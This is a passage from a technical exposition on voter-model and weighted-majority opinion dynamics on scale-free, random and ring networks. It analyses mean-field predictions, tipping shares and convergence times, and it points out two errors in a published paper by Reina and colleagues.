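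Agents reach agreement in two stages. Within roughly one sweep, the proportion holding A becomes about the same among agents of every degree. This common share then drifts until one opinion disappears. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) reports a single run on a network of 200,000 agents, in which the first stage lasted 1.78 time steps and the group agreed after 1,742. On a complete graph of that size, the average time to agreement from an even split would be about 139,000 sweeps.

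How strongly hubs shorten the process depends on how common they are. In a scale-free network, the fraction of agents with degree k is proportional to k^(−ν), and a smaller exponent ν means more very large hubs. Sood and Redner found the following growth with group size:

| Exponent ν | Convergence time grows as |
|---|---|
| above 3 | N |
| 3 | N / ln N |
| between 2 and 3 | N^((2ν − 4)/(ν − 1)) |
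| 2 | (ln N)² |
| below 2 | constant |

They tested the middle range on ten networks per setting, with 100 runs each. For ν = 2.5, the predicted power of N was 0.67, and the simulations gave 0.67 to 0.68. For ν = 2.7, the prediction was 0.82, but the simulations gave 0.77 to 0.79. They attributed this gap to finite-size effects that vanish slowly. Times were almost the same on networks where neighbours' degrees were correlated.

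These results describe drift between equal options. When one option is clearly better, its advantage drives the group towards it and convergence time grows only with ln N, so hubs have much less slow drift to shorten. In simulations of 500 agents on scale-free networks with a minimum degree of 2, Reina and colleagues found that the average decision time rose only slightly as the exponent increased and hubs became rarer. They interpret this as supporting the voter-model result and extending it to other values of α. Those simulations had the same 50,000-step limit, so the averages may understate how much longer the slowest groups took.

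## How the degree distribution shifts the outcome

The share of agents holding opinion A describes the whole group on the complete graph, but not on a network where agents hear different votes. An agent with two neighbours can hear only three combinations (two As, two Bs, or one of each), while an agent with sixty hears a mix close to the group's average. Reina and colleagues extended their equation to such networks with the heterogeneous mean-field model, a method from epidemiology that predicts how a disease spreads among people with different numbers of contacts.

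### Whose opinions an agent hears

Let p_k be the fraction of agents with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ the average degree. Following a random link to one of its ends leads to an agent of degree k with probability k p_k/⟨k⟩, so well-connected agents turn up as neighbours more often than others.

The usual way to write this uses the excess degree, which is the number of links a neighbour has besides the one that leads to it. The probability that a neighbour has excess degree k is

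q_k = (k + 1) p_(k+1) / ⟨k⟩.

In the earlier example, 450 agents have four links each and 50 hubs have 64 each, so the average degree is 10. Then q_3 = 4 × 0.9/10 = 0.36 and q_63 = 64 × 0.1/10 = 0.64. The hubs are a tenth of the group but make up 64% of the neighbours that agents listen to.

If a_k is the share of degree-k agents that hold A, the probability that a random neighbour holds A is

⟨a⟩ = Σ q_k a_(k+1).

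Sood and Redner call this link-weighted share ω. It can differ greatly from a headcount. If the 50 hubs in the example hold B and everyone else holds A, 90% of the agents favour A but ⟨a⟩ is only 0.36.

### From two neighbours to any number

Take an agent with two neighbours, whose excess degrees are j₁ and j₂. The probability that the neighbours have these excess degrees and both hold A is

q_(j₁) a_(j₁+1) × q_(j₂) a_(j₂+1).

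Summing this over all j₁ and j₂ gives ⟨a⟩², since each neighbour contributes one factor of ⟨a⟩. Similarly, both neighbours hold B with probability (1 − ⟨a⟩)², and they disagree with probability 2⟨a⟩(1 − ⟨a⟩).

If both hold A, the agent adopts A. If both hold B, it adopts B. If they disagree, it hears one full vote for A and Q of a vote for B, so A's weighted share is 1/(1 + Q). The share of degree-2 agents holding A therefore changes at the rate

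da₂/dt = ⟨a⟩² + 2⟨a⟩(1 − ⟨a⟩) P_α(1/(1 + Q)) − a₂.

When 20% of the group holds A (⟨a⟩ = 0.2), with Q = 0.9 and α = 0.5, an agent with two neighbours adopts A with probability 0.24, compared with 0.12 for an agent on the complete graph. With α = 0, the two probabilities are 0.36 and 0. An agent with two neighbours often sees a tie in numbers, and A's higher quality decides every tie in its favour.

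For an agent with k neighbours, the number n who hold A follows a binomial distribution, and the agent adopts A with probability

G_k = Σ C(k, n) ⟨a⟩^n (1 − ⟨a⟩)^(k−n) P_α( n / (n + Q(k − n)) ),

where the sum runs from n = 0 to k and C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n neighbours out of k. Each a_k changes at the rate G_k − a_k. Since G_k depends on the other agents only through ⟨a⟩, weighting these equations by k p_k/⟨k⟩ and adding them up leaves a single equation:

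d⟨a⟩/dt = Σ (k p_k/⟨k⟩) G_k − ⟨a⟩.

Reina and colleagues write the same sum in terms of excess degree. With its solution, one can calculate the share for every degree from G_k.

In the hub example, under exact majority voting with Q = 0.9 and ⟨a⟩ = 0.36, the agents with four links adopt A with probability 0.45 and the hubs with probability about 0.03. The link-weighted share falls, and the group ends on the worse option although nine agents in ten began with the better one. Lambiotte's *How does degree heterogeneity affect an order-disorder transition?* studied a noisy majority rule on similar networks with only two degrees and found that the transition between order and disorder depends on the ratio of the two degrees.

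The derivation makes two strong assumptions: the degrees of linked agents are unrelated, and neighbours' opinions are independent draws. In effect, each agent meets a new random sample of neighbours on every turn. Real neighbours stay the same from turn to turn and influence one another, so their opinions tend to agree more often than they would under the binomial count.

Zhou and Lipowsky, in *Activity patterns on random scale-free networks*, derived an equation of the same form for exact majority voting between equally good options. They point out that the first assumption fails in scale-free networks with an exponent below 3 if no two agents may share more than one link. Hubs then run out of other hubs to connect to, so their neighbours have lower degrees on average. Reina and colleagues simulated networks with this restriction, and two of the three exponents they used are below 3.

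### What each degree contributes near consensus

Suppose nearly everyone holds B and ⟨a⟩ is tiny. An agent of degree k then has one neighbour with opinion A with a probability of about k⟨a⟩, and hardly ever more than one. If it has one, A's weighted share is 1/(1 + (k − 1)Q). Supporters of A multiply if

Σ (k p_k/⟨k⟩) × k P_α( 1/(1 + (k − 1)Q) ) > 1,

and die out if the sum is below 1. Near consensus on A, the corresponding condition for supporters of B to multiply is

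Σ (k p_k/⟨k⟩) × k P_α( Q/(k − 1 + Q) ) > 1.

Both sums are averages over link ends, and the second factor in each is the contribution of an agent of a given degree. The table lists these contributions near consensus on B at Q = 0.9. Contributions above 1 help A spread.

| Degree | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
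| 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Complete graph (α/Q) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Hubs contribute almost exactly α/Q, the value for the complete graph. A hub is more likely than other agents to have a supporter of A among its neighbours, but it gives that one vote correspondingly less weight. The two effects nearly cancel, and even at degree 10 the contribution is within about 5% of α/Q.

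Agents of degree 2 are the exception. Their contribution is

1 + ((1 − Q)/(1 + Q))^α,

which is above 1 for every α and every Q below 1. A lone supporter of A ties in numbers with a degree-2 agent's other neighbour and wins on quality, so it convinces the agent more than half the time. Near consensus on A, the same agents contribute 1 − ((1 − Q)/(1 + Q))^α, which is always below 1. They therefore undermine the wrong consensus and protect the right one, whatever the pooling error.

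An agent with a single neighbour copies that neighbour at every α. Its contribution is exactly 1 near either consensus, so it slows the group's decision without favouring either option.

When one option is much better, agents with more than two neighbours behave like those with two. A single supporter of A outvotes all k − 1 supporters of B if (k − 1)Q is below 1. At Q = 0.3, this holds for agents with up to four neighbours.

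For the weighted voter model, the equation predicts success on any network of this kind. A's weighted share among an agent's neighbours is never smaller than A's share of their numbers, which averages ⟨a⟩. At α = 1, the link-weighted share therefore rises from any mixed start, unless every agent has only one neighbour. The network can widen or narrow the range of pooling errors at which A always wins, but this range always includes α = 1.

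### Networks in which every agent has the same degree

If all agents have degree k, each sum has a single term and the boundaries have exact formulas. Take degree 4 and Q = 0.5. Near consensus on B, an agent with one A neighbour hears one vote for A and 1.5 for B. A's weighted share is 0.4, and the gap between the options is 0.2. The contribution is then

4 × (1/2 − 1/2 × 0.2^α) = 2(1 − 0.2^α),

which reaches 1 when 0.2^α is one half, at α = ln 2/ln 5 = 0.43. Near consensus on A, an agent with one B neighbour hears half a vote for B and three for A. The gap is 5/7, and the contribution reaches 1 at α = ln 2/ln 1.4 = 2.06. A wins from any mixed start if α lies between 0.43 and 2.06, compared with 0.50 and 2.00 on the complete graph.

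For any degree with (k − 1)Q above 1, the lower limit is

α = ln(1 − 2/k) / ln(1 − 2/(1 + (k − 1)Q)),

and the upper limit is

α = ln(1 − 2/k) / ln(1 − 2Q/(k − 1 + Q)).

Reina and colleagues give these formulas for even degrees, but they also hold for odd degrees. The table also shows the tipping share under exact majority voting, found by solving G_k = ⟨a⟩ at α = 0.

| Degree | A always wins, Q = 0.5 | A always wins, Q = 0.9 | Tipping share at α = 0, Q = 0.9 |
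|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | every α | every α | none |
| 3 | 0 to 2.15 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 to 2.06 | 0.89 to 1.12 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 2.03 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.49 to 2.01 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.42 |
| Complete graph | 0.50 to 2.00 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.47 |

When the choice is hard, a regular network in which each agent has about four or more neighbours has nearly the same range boundaries as a complete graph.

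The tipping share is less simple, because it depends on whether the degree is even or odd. An agent with four neighbours can see a two-to-two split, which A wins on quality. An agent with five neighbours always sees a majority of at least three to two, and three votes for B at weight 0.9 still outweigh two full votes for A. With Q = 0.9 and an odd degree below 19, quality therefore never changes the decision of an agent that follows the exact majority, and the group ends on whichever option starts ahead. With degree 4, the group reaches consensus on B only if less than 23% of the agents start on A.

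The predictions for α = 0 need some caution because agents that always follow their neighbours' exact majority can freeze into local clusters, as in the example of two communities joined by a link, and the binomial count cannot represent such clusters. The entry for degree 2 also needs caution because a connected network in which everyone has two neighbours is a ring, and the model often fails on rings.

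### Predictions for scale-free networks

Reina and colleagues write γ for the exponent of a scale-free network, which is ν in the voter-model results above. A larger exponent makes hubs rarer and leaves more agents near the minimum degree.

How much this matters depends on where the links lead. A finite network has a largest degree, which Cohen and Havlin, in *Scale-Free Networks are Ultrasmall*, put at roughly the minimum degree times N^(1/(γ−1)). With this cut-off, 500 agents and a minimum degree of 2, the degree distribution gives the following values:

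| Exponent γ | Largest degree | Average degree | Agents with degree 2 | Link ends at degree-2 agents | Same, infinite network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 355 | 6.2 | 44% | 14% | 9% |
| 2.6 | 97 | 3.9 | 54% | 28% | 26% |
| 3.1 | 39 | 3.0 | 64% | 43% | 42% |

At γ = 2.2, nearly half the agents have only two neighbours, but few links lead to them because the hubs have most of the link ends. A small group of A supporters is therefore mostly linked to agents that respond like members of a complete graph. At γ = 3.1, more than 40% of link ends lead to agents with two neighbours, which favour A whenever those neighbours disagree.

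Numerical solutions of the equation, using the same rule for the largest degree but capping it at 499, show how far this shifts the outcome. The first two columns of results give the smallest pooling error at which A wins from any mixed start. The last column gives the tipping share for the exact majority rule in terms of ⟨a⟩. If opinions are assigned at random, ⟨a⟩ equals the share of agents on average.

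| Network | Lower limit of α, Q = 0.5 | Lower limit of α, Q = 0.9 | Tipping share at α = 0, Q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Minimum degree 3, γ = 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Minimum degree 3, γ = 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Minimum degree 2, γ = 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Minimum degree 2, γ = 2.6 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Minimum degree 2, γ = 3.1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

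With a minimum degree of 2, a higher exponent helps considerably. At Q = 0.5 and γ = 3.1, consensus on B is unstable at every positive α, so the equation predicts no mistakes. At Q = 0.9, the lower limit of the region where A always wins moves only from 0.88 to 0.81, but the tipping share under exact majority voting falls from 0.45 to 0.18. Groups can still make mistakes below that limit, but from far fewer starting splits, so the change in the limit understates the improvement.

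When the minimum degree is 3, no agent has two neighbours and the exponent hardly matters for hard choices. It matters somewhat more at Q = 0.5, where one supporter of A casts as many votes as two supporters of B. An agent of degree 3 with a single A neighbour then faces a tie and adopts A half the time, so it contributes 1.5.

Adding agents of degree 1 barely changes the prediction. They contribute exactly 1, so they drop out of the comparison, and in an infinite network with a given exponent, the boundary is the same whether the minimum degree is 1 or 2.

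The upper limit, beyond which the group deadlocks, also changes very little. At Q = 0.9 and minimum degree 2, it rises from 1.12 at γ = 2.2 to 1.16 at γ = 3.1.

### Simulations on scale-free networks

Reina and colleagues simulated 500 agents on scale-free networks with γ = 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 and minimum degrees of 1, 2 and 3. The number of runs, the random starts and the time limit were the same as on the complete graph. They also varied γ continuously at quality ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

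With minimum degrees of 1 and 2, the region in which the groups reliably chose A grew as γ increased, and the region with mistakes shrank. The deadlock region barely changed. With a minimum degree of 3, a higher γ improved accuracy only slightly. These results agree with the predicted role of degree-2 agents. The networks with minimum degree 1 are less directly comparable, however, because the researchers built them with a different method, the Simon model, to keep them connected.

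The simulated groups chose A, the better option, over a wider range of Q and α than the equation guarantees. Part of the difference arises because the stability map marks every setting in which B could win from some start, while the simulation map records how often B actually won from random starts. For example, where the tipping share is 0.18, a group should agree on A in about 82% of runs, but the stability map still marks the setting as one where mistakes are possible.

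At γ = 3.1, Q = 0.9 and α = 0, A's link-weighted share falls under the equation by less than 0.01 per sweep whenever it is below the tipping share. Random fluctuations in a group of 500 are larger than that, so some groups that start below the tipping share can still cross it.

A third possible cause is that neighbours' opinions are not independent. A calculation based on the network's actual links, like the one in *Quenched mean-field theory for the majority-vote model on complex networks*, could show how much of the remaining difference comes from who is linked to whom.

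Raising the exponent from 2.2 to 3.1 removes hubs, but it also halves the average degree, from about 6 to 3 by the estimates above. These simulations therefore cannot separate the effect of removing hubs from the effect of having fewer links. In the equation, the gain in accuracy comes mainly from links that lead to agents with two neighbours, and hubs matter because they draw links away from those agents.

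Njougouo and colleagues simulated groups without zealots on a scale-free network with a minimum degree of 8 and γ = 3. Every group agreed on A up to α = 1, but at α = 1.5 the groups stayed divided, with about half the agents on each side. These outcomes match those on the complete graph, as they should, because at such degrees every agent contributes nearly α/Q. The runs confirm the deadlock, but they do not test how easily a group can agree on the wrong option, because all of them started from an even split, which is already on A's side of the tipping share.

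### Hubs and the time to agree

The random drift behind the voter-model results cannot explain why decision times also rose slightly with γ for agents that follow the majority.

Zhou and Lipowsky describe another mechanism. If slightly more than half the links lead to supporters of one option, an agent with many neighbours is more likely to see a majority for it than an agent with few. In a group that starts near an even split, the lead in ⟨a⟩ is multiplied in each simultaneous round by roughly

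√(2/π) × ⟨k^(3/2)⟩ / ⟨k⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over all agents. The same average of k^(3/2) appears in the noise threshold of Chen and colleagues. For γ above 5/2 this factor does not depend on the size of the network, and the time needed to leave an even split grows as ln N. For γ below 5/2 the factor itself grows with N, because larger networks have larger hubs, and the time stays bounded however large the group is.

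They tested this on networks of 262,144 agents, starting with opinions evenly split (⟨a⟩ = 0.5) and stopping when ⟨a⟩ fell below 0.25 or rose above 0.75. The most common time was six rounds at γ = 2.25 and nine at γ = 2.75. Both networks had an average degree of about 20, because the researchers raised the minimum degree from 5 to 9 at γ = 2.75 to compensate for the rarer hubs. The difference therefore comes from how the links are distributed rather than how many there are, which the simulations with pooling error cannot establish.

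Further simulations on networks without duplicate links also agreed with the predicted growth, even though neighbours' degrees are correlated in these networks. This suggests that ignoring the correlations introduces little error, at least for exact majority voting, equally good options and minimum degrees of 5 or more. The simulations are weaker evidence for networks where many agents have only two neighbours.

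### Erdős–Rényi networks

An Erdős–Rényi network links each pair of agents independently with the same probability p, so degrees cluster around the average and there are no large hubs. Reina and colleagues simulated 200 agents at p = 0.02, which gives an average of about four neighbours, and at p = 0.2, which gives about 40. The procedure was otherwise the same.

The simulated outcomes matched the heterogeneous mean-field model well, especially at p = 0.2. As on the complete graph, groups took longer to reach consensus in settings close to the deadlock region. Varying p seemed to make no difference at either of two fixed quality ratios. When the choice was easy (Q = 0.2), the groups nearly always agreed on A, with mistakes possible only at very small α. When it was harder (Q = 0.8), they made mistakes at low α, chose A reliably near α = 1 and deadlocked at high α.

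This is because only about 7% of link ends lead to agents with two neighbours even at p = 0.02, compared with 43% in the scale-free network with γ = 3.1. At p = 0.1 the average agent has 20 neighbours, and hardly any have as few as two. Most values of p therefore produce networks that resemble a complete graph in this model.

In the sparser setting, with p = 0.02, an average of 3.6 of the 200 agents have no links, and about 97% of networks have at least one such isolated agent. An isolated agent receives no votes and cannot change its opinion, so a group with isolated agents on both sides can never reach consensus. Reina and colleagues assume connected networks throughout but do not say whether they discarded disconnected networks or removed isolated agents. The comparison at p = 0.2 avoids this problem, so it is more reliable.

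### Two errors in the published paper

The preprint and the published version both contain two statements that conflict with other results. The first is that a higher exponent γ shortens the average path, the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents. Cohen and Havlin found the opposite. In random scale-free networks, the average path grows as ln ln N for exponents between 2 and 3, as ln N/ln ln N at 3, and as ln N above 3. Paths lengthen because a higher exponent makes hubs rarer, and hubs provide shortcuts.

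*How to calculate the main characteristics of random graphs* gives an approximate path length of 2/(3 − γ) + 1/2 for very large networks with exponents γ between 2 and 3. This is 3 links at γ = 2.2 and 5.5 at γ = 2.6. The two calculations differ on whether the length keeps growing with N in this range, and neither is precise for 500 agents, but in both, paths get longer as γ rises.

Correcting this statement makes the paper's interpretation more consistent. Reina and colleagues argue that groups on networks with a higher γ are more accurate because they are less connected, and they use the average path length as a measure of connectivity. Shorter paths would have indicated that these networks are better connected. Longer paths indicate that they are less connected, as does their lower average degree.

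The second error is in the appendix on Erdős–Rényi networks, which describes agents with α close to 1 as using the majority rule. The paper defines α = 1 as the voter model and α = 0 as the majority rule. In the simulations at Q = 0.8, agents reliably agreed on A near α = 1, which fits the range of 0.80 to 1.25 predicted for the complete graph. Read literally, the appendix implies that majority voting gave the most accurate decisions, but in these simulations copying a single vote did.

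## Ring networks, where the mean-field prediction fails

In the heterogeneous mean-field model, an agent hears a fresh random sample of the group on every turn. On a ring, it hears the same few neighbors every time, and those neighbors mostly hear one another. Reina and colleagues included rings as a cautionary case because the equation's predictions don't match the simulations there.

The complete-graph simulations were repeated on rings of 500 agents, each linked to its m nearest neighbours on either side, which gives every agent degree 2m. These runs used m = 2, 3 and 10, with the same random starts and step limit as before. At m = 2, the groups reliably agreed on A over a much larger range of Q and α than the mean-field equation predicts. The gap narrowed as m increased. Rings with low m also decided quickly, so the simulations showed no trade-off between speed and accuracy.

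### Rewiring the ring

To test whether the wiring was responsible, Reina and colleagues gradually scrambled the ring with m = 3. Each rewiring step replaces two separate links, say between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 3 and 4, with links from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. All four agents keep six neighbours, so the equation's prediction does not change.

They compared 0, 20 and 500 steps. On the original ring, the shortest path between two agents averages 42 links. Shortcuts across the circle quickly reduce this average towards about 4, the value for a random network in which each agent has six links. As the paths became shorter, the simulated outcomes moved towards the mean-field prediction.

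A few shortcuts have a large effect. The ring has 1,500 links, and 20 steps replace fewer than 3% of them. Even 500 steps leave about half of the original links, if links are chosen at random.

The degree distribution cannot explain the mismatch, since it did not change during the test. The test does not isolate the effect of path length, because rewiring also breaks up shared neighbourhoods. On the original ring, 60% of the pairs among an agent's six neighbours are directly linked.

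### Following a boundary at α = 0

Reina and colleagues suggest that the mean-field prediction fails on the ring because the ring is not well mixed, but they do not explain how this helps the better option. The argument below is not in their paper and is simplest under the exact majority rule.

Suppose a long block of A agents meets a long block of B agents. The B agent at the edge has m neighbours in the A block and m in its own. It breaks this tie by quality and adopts A on its next turn. The A agent at the edge has the same tie and keeps its opinion. The boundary can therefore move only into the B block, at an average speed of one agent per sweep when the choice is hard.

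On the complete graph, the same agents would hear the whole group. If only 20% of the group held A, they would all adopt B. On the ring, supporters of B further away do not influence the boundary, so B can lose ground there even when it has a large lead overall.

A run of m + 1 neighbouring A agents is enough to start this process. Each member has the other m members among its 2m neighbours, so it sees at least a tie and never switches. The B agents on either side also see at least a tie and join the run one by one.

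If each agent starts with A with probability p, the expected number of separate runs of at least m + 1 agents holding A is about N p^(m+1) (1 − p). For m = 2, N = 500 and p = 0.2, this is 3.2, and the chance of at least one such run is 1 − e^(−3.2), or 96%. The table compares this chance with the tipping share from the heterogeneous mean-field equation, both at α = 0 and Q = 0.9.

| Neighbours on either side (m) | Predicted tipping share | Chance of a run that cannot shrink, 20% start | Same, 40% start |
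|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.47 | almost 0 | 1% |

From a 20% start, the equation predicts agreement on B at all three values of m. At m = 2, the ring almost always contains a run from which A can take over. At m = 10, a run of eleven is very rare at the start, so A depends on blocks that form during the first few sweeps. This is consistent with the equation matching the simulation better at m = 10.

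These chances understate A's prospects because smaller clusters can also grow. At m = 2, an isolated pair of A agents has an even chance of survival. Four agents can change. The two in the pair would switch to B, and the two B agents beside them would switch to A. If one of those B agents has its turn first, the pair becomes a permanent run of three.

About 12% of rings with m = 2 contain no run of three, averaged over uniformly random starts, so the error rate at α = 0 should be below 12%, compared with 23% from the heterogeneous mean-field equation and 47% on the complete graph.

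The boundary argument also implies that the longest block of B agents determines how long the decision takes, because each block loses two members per sweep, one at each end. When m is small, the early blocks are short and disappear quickly. With large m, neighbouring agents hear nearly the same votes and form longer blocks, and the boundaries move through these no faster when the choice is hard. This could explain why rings with low m are both quick and accurate. They can still be slow in some cases, since a single run of three agents needs about 249 sweeps to take over 500 agents, which is more than the simulations allowed if each step was one agent's update.

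With a positive pooling error, agents near a boundary sometimes choose the option with fewer votes, which makes the boundary ragged. If the options were equally good, neither side would gain ground on average, because exchanging A and B would change nothing. A's higher quality makes every agent with mixed neighbours more likely to adopt A, so the boundary still drifts into B's territory. This reasoning assumes that the mixed zone stays narrow, so it fails at high α on rings with m of 2 or more, where dissenters multiply and the zone can spread through the whole ring.

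### The same mechanism in coordination games

Economists described this kind of spread much earlier. In a coordination game, players earn more if they choose the same action as those they interact with. Ellison (1993) found in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines which action prevails in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. He contrasted this with populations where players interact only with small sets of neighbours.

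*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) sets out the ring version of Ellison's argument. A player chooses action A if at least a share q* of its neighbours does, where q* is below one half. A run of k + 1 players choosing A, each with k neighbours on either side, then never switches back and spreads around the circle. The weighted majority rule has the same form, with q* = Q/(1 + Q).

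The players in these games also make occasional mistakes, so even a group that agrees on B can switch to A. With Q = 0.9 and 500 players who all interact, 237 of them would have to choose A by mistake at the same time. On a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side, two adjacent mistakes can be enough. The expected wait for A therefore does not grow with the population on a ring, but it quickly becomes extremely long in larger populations where everyone interacts. Agents with pooling error never make such mistakes in a unanimous group.

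The action that wins an even split spreads in this way, whether or not it is the better one. Weidenholzer's main example is a game in which the spreading action is safer but gives everyone a lower payoff once all have adopted it. A ring helps groups with pooling error choose well only because they break ties by quality.

How far the mechanism extends beyond rings depends on the network's shape. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) calculated the largest q* at which an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. It can never exceed one half. Setting q* = Q/(1 + Q) turns his results into limits on the quality ratio for agents that follow the exact majority:

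| Network | A can spread from a small group if Q is below |
|---|---|
| Line, any number of neighbours on either side | 1 |
| Square grid, 4 neighbours | 0.33 |
| Square grid with diagonals, 8 neighbours | 0.60 |
| Branching tree, 6 neighbours | 0.20 |

Morris showed that a choice spreads most easily when the number of agents within n steps grows slowly with n and the network is fairly uniform. On a line, that number grows in proportion to n, but in a tree it multiplies with each step, so an agent at the edge of an A block has one neighbour inside the block and the rest outside.

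This explains how rewiring can stop an advancing block on the ring. Suppose m = 3, Q = 0.9 and α = 0, and the B agent next to an advancing A block has lost one of its links into the block and gained a link to a distant supporter of B. It now has two neighbours for A and four for B, so it keeps its opinion. The agent behind it also has two for A and four for B, so the boundary stops there. The boundary can move on only if the distant neighbour switches to A.

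Twenty rewirings change the neighbours of about 80 agents, or one in six. About half of these agents can block a boundary approaching from one side, and the rest can block one approaching from the other. An A block can therefore stop growing after roughly a dozen agents in each direction, and whether it grows further depends on how much support A has elsewhere. A thoroughly rewired network looks like a tree around each agent, and in such a network A can spread from a small group only if Q is below 0.2. The heterogeneous mean-field equation gives the same limit for degree 6.

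### The two-neighbour ring: slow or deadlocked?

The mean-field prediction fails in a different way on the simplest ring, where each agent has one neighbour on either side. The equation predicts agreement on A at every pooling error. To test this, Reina and colleagues set Q to 0.9, started each run with the 500 agents split evenly between the two options, and ran about 400 simulations of 500,000 steps for each value of α. The groups agreed on A as predicted when α was below 1, but ended divided when it was above 1.

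Reina and colleagues describe this as a deadlock and attribute it to finite-size effects. They consider a ring with a single B agent left. That agent switches to A on its next turn, while each of its two neighbours may switch to B. The ratio of the probability that B gains an agent to the probability that it loses one is 1 − δ, where

δ = ((1 − Q)/(1 + Q))^α.

At high α the ratio is close to 1, and they conclude that the group can fluctuate indefinitely.

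The ratio is correct, but tracking the boundaries between blocks leads to a different conclusion. This calculation is also not in their paper. An agent inside a block has two neighbours with its own opinion and never switches, so new blocks cannot form and the number of boundaries can never rise. When a block shrinks to one agent and that agent switches, two boundaries disappear and the blocks on either side merge.

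An agent at a boundary hears one neighbour for each option and adopts A with probability (1 + δ)/2. The boundary moves into B's territory at rate (1 + δ)/2 per sweep and into A's at rate (1 − δ)/2. It moves randomly by about one agent per sweep, with an average drift of δ in A's favour. A block of B agents has two boundaries, so it loses 2δ agents per sweep on average.

| Pooling error α (Q = 0.9) | Drift δ (agents per sweep) | Average time to eliminate a block of 100 B agents (sweeps) |
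|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 220 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 950 |
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 4,100 |

The drift falls steadily as α rises, with no abrupt change at α = 1. Somewhere near that value it becomes too slow for the agents to reach a decision within 500,000 steps, or 1,000 sweeps if each step updates one agent.

At α = 1.5, a boundary drifts by only 12 agents in 1,000 sweeps, while its random movement typically carries it about 32 agents either way. If drift is ignored, the standard result for randomly moving boundaries that cancel in pairs gives an average of about 500/√(4πt) boundaries after t sweeps, so about four of the original 250 or so should remain after 1,000 sweeps. By then A should hold about 70% of the ring on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points between runs.

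The published distribution at α = 1.5 fits this pattern. The final shares were widely scattered, whereas in a genuine deadlock they would cluster around one stable mixture. There was a small peak at agreement on A and an even smaller one at agreement on B. By the estimate above, agreement on B this early should occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, so the second peak should be at most a stray run.

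The group will eventually agree. A single B block of 250 agents would take about 10,000 sweeps to disappear at α = 1.5, and a typical random start needs several thousand. A simulation ten times as long would therefore settle most of the undecided runs. The result also suggests that Reina and colleagues did not count a full sweep as one step, because practically every run at α = 1.5 would then have ended in consensus.

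Group size does affect which option wins. Support for A follows a biased random walk, like the voter model on the complete graph, in which a loss is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times as likely as a gain. From an even split, 500 agents eventually agree on A about 99.8% of the time at α = 1.5, but about 80% at α = 2.

The slow decision itself is not a finite-size effect. A ring of 5,000 agents would also have about 70% on A after 1,000 sweeps, only with less variation between runs. The mean-field equation for this ring is

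da/dt = δa(1 − a),

which takes a group of 500 from an even split to a single dissenter in about 515 sweeps at α = 1.5. It assumes that agents with one neighbour on each side of the question remain common as long as both opinions have support. On the ring, such agents exist only at the boundaries, and most boundaries disappear early.

### Corrections for group size

Two kinds of refinement could improve a mean-field prediction, and they address different errors. The refined mean-field approximation of Gast and colleagues corrects for chance in groups of limited size. If all agents update together and each adopts A with probability f(a), the ordinary prediction μ follows μ_(t+1) = f(μ_t). The refined prediction for the average share is μ_t + v_t/N, where

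v_(t+1) = f′(μ_t) v_t + ½ f″(μ_t) w_t,

w_(t+1) = f(μ_t)(1 − f(μ_t)) + f′(μ_t)² w_t.

Both v and w start at zero, and w_t/N approximates the variance of the share. Random fluctuations shift the average whenever f is curved, because upward and downward deviations of equal size then have different effects.

In two examples with a single stable end state, the typical error of the refined prediction was below 1% with only 10 objects. The refined prediction did less well in an example with two absorbing states, which resemble consensus on A and consensus on B. There it improved on the ordinary prediction but was still far from the exact values with 10 objects, and it became very accurate only in larger groups.

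The proof requires f to have a continuous second derivative. On the complete graph, the pooling-error formula meets this condition at a tied vote only if α = 1 or α > 2. The theorem therefore does not cover a group that passes through a tie under the majority rule.

This correction is unsuitable for rings, whatever the value of α. It assumes that agents respond only to the overall shares, but the errors on a ring come from which agents hear which others. The correction also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the errors persist however large the ring is.

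### Keeping track of linked pairs

The pair approximation accounts for network structure more directly by tracking the share of links that join agents with different opinions, as well as the share of agents holding A. It can therefore represent clusters of agents who support the same option, which the ordinary mean-field equation rules out. As *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019) points out, the method still neglects dependencies between agents that have no direct link.

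Applied to the two-neighbour ring, the method shows both the gain and the limit. Let ρ be the share of links that join an A agent to a B agent. With A near one half, the pair approximation gives

dρ/dt = −2ρ²,

so ρ falls roughly as 1/(2t), compared with 1/√(4πt) for the moving boundaries. The table gives the three predictions after 1,000 sweeps for 500 agents that start evenly split in random order, with Q = 0.9 and α = 1.5.

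| Method | Share holding A | Boundaries left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equation | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Pair approximation | 54% | 0.25 |
| Moving boundaries | about 70% | about 4 |

The pair approximation captures how disagreement between neighbours becomes rare while both opinions still have many supporters, but it removes boundaries too fast. It treats an agent's two neighbours as independent of each other given the agent's own opinion, so it overestimates how often a block consists of a single agent. On the actual ring, most short blocks have already vanished. Because the approximation leaves too few boundaries, it underestimates how much A gains.

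Schweitzer and Behera reached a similar conclusion for related voting rules on a two-neighbour ring, where agents also count their own opinion. The mean-field approximation failed to reproduce their simulations, and the pair approximation only partly succeeded. They obtained a very good match by tracking the probabilities of all eight opinion patterns in three adjacent agents. Updating these three agents depends on the opinions of five, so they estimated the probability of each five-agent pattern from the overlapping groups of three within it. This method suits a ring because its agents have a fixed order, but a network with more neighbours per agent has many more patterns to track.

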